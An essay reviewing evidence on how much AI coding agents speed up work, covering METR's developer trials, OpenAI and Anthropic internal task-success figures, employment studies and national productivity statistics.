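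One task was to fix a function in stdlib, a JavaScript library, that splits text into sentences. The function was treating each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes.

When the coin toss allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

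Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The trial covered much of what benchmarks leave out. The developers submitted their changes for each project's ordinary review, and the recorded time included any revisions reviewers asked for. They also had to define each task before the coin toss, so they couldn't look faster with AI by splitting one job into several. But there were only 16 developers, and they reported their own times. The raw times differed by 34%. METR adjusted this to 19% to account for task difficulty, because the coin toss happened to assign AI to slightly harder tasks.

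### What may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the models lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

Developers lost time to unreliable output in the ways the formula for expected savings describes. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. METR labeled screen recordings of 74 tasks in intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share idle. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it.

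The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well, since an agent can save little time for someone who already knows which line to change. This agrees with METR's earlier finding that maintainers completed small jobs in their own code 5 to 18 times as fast as skilled outsiders.

The results also fit the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On METR's curve, the model has about a one-in-three chance of completing a task that takes a newcomer two hours. The trial's tasks took two hours on average for people already familiar with the work, so many would have been beyond the model. For this kind of work, the horizon was a better guide than the model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

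Becker and colleagues found evidence against six other causes, including unfamiliar software. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor. Other explanations are still possible. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier. METR also warns that 246 tasks are too few to test so many explanations separately.

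### A follow-up with missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some smaller and less mature than those in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both margins include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

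METR considers both figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

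A small number of missing tasks can hide most of a gain. Suppose a set of tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 60% on one in five and by 5% on the rest. AI would save 16% of the total time. If developers keep the tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how long each task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

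Task selection had already affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that he had left out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large, open-ended new projects. The 19% slowdown may therefore be accurate for the tasks in the trial but too pessimistic about AI's effect on the developers' work as a whole.

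*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the second trial and estimates an overall time saving of 6%. On tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, the estimate is 12%, compared with 5% on the others. If that difference is real, developers could tell to some degree where AI would help, even though they overestimated how much. The difference also fits the fact that delegating a short task can't save much time.

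### Trials in which AI saved time

Other trials have found large gains, usually on different work. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, took 56% less time. Everyone had the same task, which needed no knowledge of an existing project, and could see the tests their code had to pass. Becker and colleagues point out that the models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. They also cite a 2024 trial at a company by Paradis and colleagues, which found a 21% time saving on a set task.

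In a small 2026 trial, Nadgir and colleagues took 2.1 times as long to reproduce results from scientific papers without an agent as with one.

| Trial | People | Work | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Programmers given one exercise | A basic web server, with visible tests | 56% less |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Developers at a company | A set coding task | 21% less |
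| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | 16 experienced contributors | Real work on their own projects | 19% more |
| METR, 2026 | 10 of the same contributors | Real work, with some tasks held back | 18% less (uncertain) |
| METR, 2026 | 47 other open-source developers | Real work, with some tasks held back | 4% less (uncertain) |
| Nadgir and colleagues, 2026 | 5 of the researchers | Rerunning the code behind papers | 52% less |

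The largest time savings came on well-defined tasks in code that was new to the person. Benchmark tasks are similar, so these results are consistent with the high scores. The 2025 slowdown came on work that benchmarks represent poorly. But the tools also changed over these years, and no trial gave the same people both kinds of work, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

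Several field studies have reported that AI raised programmers' output by 14 to 51%, but they counted lines of code, code changes or pull requests. METR's first trial shows how misleading such counts can be. When developers could use AI, they took 19% longer to finish tasks, but they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Counting lines would therefore have shown a gain of about 24% per hour worked.

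### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The trials mostly tested older models, but AI companies have published records of how their own staff use the latest ones. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November 18, the company estimated how often its agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

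| Estimated time for a person | Completed without human help, March | Completed without human help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Longer tasks are harder here by about as much as METR's curve predicts. Task length doubles from the first row to the second, and the odds of failure doubled in March and grew about 1.6 times in October, compared with an average of 1.8 times on METR's own test. The near-flat slopes that Mertens and colleagues found in many occupations don't seem to apply to this work, perhaps because research code has many steps that depend on earlier ones.

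Success rates are much lower than METR's tests suggest, though. Extending the October figures gives a 50% success rate on tasks that take a little over two hours. The reported horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, roughly 18 times as long.

METR's timings come from people new to the code. On the small jobs where METR compared the two groups, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own code, that difference would explain most of the gap. OpenAI's standard is also stricter in one respect, because a run doesn't count as unaided if a researcher makes even a single correction.

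Success varied even more by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. EconoTimes does not report that OpenAI compared tasks of equal length, and the monitoring tasks may well have been shorter. But for length alone to explain the difference, the serving tasks would have to be about 17 times as long if success declined with length at METR's rate, or 39 times as long at the rate in OpenAI's October figures. That is possible if a monitoring task is a ten-minute check and a serving task is a day's programming. Otherwise, the type of work must matter too, and a researcher who knew only that a task would take three hours could not judge well whether to delegate it.

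OpenAI did the measuring itself. In its September report on the same subject, it said it had used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and had excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It has since updated the method. An AI judge may overrate work, as the Center for AI Safety's did with freelance projects. OpenAI's classifier may have had better evidence, such as a researcher's complaint later in the session, but no outside group has published a check of its judgments.

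OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, the success rate would have risen even without better models, but if they began delegating harder tasks, the rise understates the models' progress. The September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which makes the shift to harder tasks more likely, although both changes could have happened.

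An agent can be useful without finishing a task alone. OpenAI found that in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September, a person had intervened at least once. A benchmark that gives an agent a single attempt doesn't measure success with this kind of help, and neither does the 46% figure.

Researchers behave as though agents help them. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. The same researchers criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". METR's developers badly misjudged how much time AI saved them, so neither the spending nor the survey proves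 a gain of that size. Still, it would be surprising if so many researchers were wrong about whether agents help at all. OpenAI's teams also needed less human support. Attendance at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

### Success by task length among Claude's users

Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 analyzed how customers used Claude in November 2025, just before the release of Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports that the data came from a million conversations on Claude's website and a million transcripts from the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether it had succeeded. By these estimates, it succeeded on about 60% of API tasks under an hour and about 45% of those over five hours.

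These results don't fit METR's curve. On METR's average slope, a single doubling of task length would lower success from 60% to 45%. Every task in Anthropic's longer group is at least five times as long as any in the shorter group, and a fivefold increase alone should have lowered success to about 27%. The results are closer to the nearly flat slopes that Mertens and colleagues found.

Customers' choices probably make success fall less steeply with task length in the usage records. A company that builds software around Claude is unlikely to keep sending it five-hour tasks that always fail, so the hardest long jobs may never appear in the records, whereas METR's agents had to attempt every task in the set. Claude's judgments of success may also contribute, because a transcript often ends before anyone has used the result. A report that reads well but contains a wrong figure could easily be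 counted as a success, and a longer report has more places for such an error.

The 60% success rate on tasks under an hour comes from Claude's verdicts, so if Claude was too generous, the true rate was lower. In late 2025, models were solving most of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified but failing about two in five of the short jobs that paying customers sent them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic halved its forecasts of AI's effect on productivity after accounting for such failures.

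Experience with the tool may also matter. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. They may have learned to delegate better. But people who got poor results from the start are also more likely to have stopped using Claude, which would produce the same pattern even if no one's skill improved.

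### More output and less time to read it

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) covers a company that has built much of its work around agents. As agents spread, Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per sales representative and processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Tracking the same people gives better evidence than comparing enthusiasts with everyone else, though employees may adopt a tool just when they have a lot of work that suits it.

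By August 2026, the agents that employees used directly were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Employees could not read all the output. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor agents and summarize their activity, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Hiring managers put more weight on judgment and less on technical expertise.

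These findings support the view that checking limits how much an agent can save, but they don't show how much of the extra output was good. More code per person is a clear gain only if defects and review time don't grow with it, and the study's key findings cover neither. Maintainers often reject code that passes its tests, so a count of finished code could overstate the gain.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes another measure for companies to track, the share of their AI research that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure gives more weight to tasks that take people longer and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It isn't comparable to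 OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers had already chosen to delegate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This is close to what Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5, when it found no sustained doubling of the pace of its development work.

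METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and more computing power or better ideas could also have sped up progress. Outsiders can't judge this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measure also depends on clearly defined tasks, the kind that agents do best. If METR is right, agents help a great deal at a company that knows them well, even though they still fail many of the tasks its staff might give them.

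### Interviews and national statistics

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often required the company to reorganize roles and workplaces around it. Companies that had tried AI and given it up were not in the sample.

Interviews and surveys show what people believe about AI, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. In METR's first trial, the 16 developers' estimate of AI's effect was 39 percentage points away from the measured effect. In a survey, they would have reported a substantial time saving. People who have never tried to delegate a task to an agent also can't say whether it would have succeeded.

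National productivity statistics don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, but they combine its effect with everything else in the economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Widespread automation of office work might produce a sudden jump in productivity, and the figure doesn't show one. AI may still have produced a smaller gain, since growth might have been slower without it.

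The figure also can't show why the gain isn't larger. If AI saves 40% of the time on the work people use it for, but they use it for only 5% of all working hours, it frees 2% of total hours. It also frees 2% if it saves only 4% of the time but people use it for half of their hours. Output per hour would rise by the same amount in both cases, although the first economy is slowly adopting a powerful technology and nearly everyone in the second already uses a weak one.

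Telling them apart requires knowing how much people use AI for each kind of task and how much time it saves them. Companies' usage records help measure use, but only a comparison with similar work done without AI can show the time saved. METR's follow-up shows how hard that comparison becomes when the people who benefit most refuse to work without AI.

### Whether slow adoption explains the gap

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's abilities. They still call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. On this view, a model can max out a benchmark in a few months while its effects take much longer to appear, because people first have to change how they work.

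The companies in Anthropic's interviews fit this account, since they often had to reorganize before they got the most from AI. Anthropic's own experience fits too, since its staff needed new tools to keep track of their agents. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. By then, models were solving about four in five tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Even in programming, use was far behind the scores, although other agents and suggestions inside code editors would add to the 4%.

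Slow adoption can't explain the 2025 slowdown, however. METR gave the developers the tools, trained them and let them decide when to use AI. No manager or legal department restricted them, and they were still slower. A defender of the slow-adoption view could reply that the developers had only added AI to an old routine, working on one task at a time and reading all the code. By the second trial, some developers were running several agents at once and choosing different kinds of tasks, and the returning ones may have become faster. But the models had also improved by then, so the second trial can't separate the effect of better models from that of new work habits.

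Employees elsewhere may be slow to adopt agents, but that explanation fits OpenAI less well. Its researchers have early access to the best models, and more than two-thirds of them have at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Yet in October those agents failed to complete, without help, more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them.

Weak reliability and slow adoption can also cause each other. A company that lets agents write code but not send emails to clients has responded sensibly to mistakes that are hard to detect and impossible to undo, though it may look slow to adopt AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, better management would help companies get more from agents in programming and data analysis,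 but much open-ended work would have to wait for better agents or better ways to check their output.
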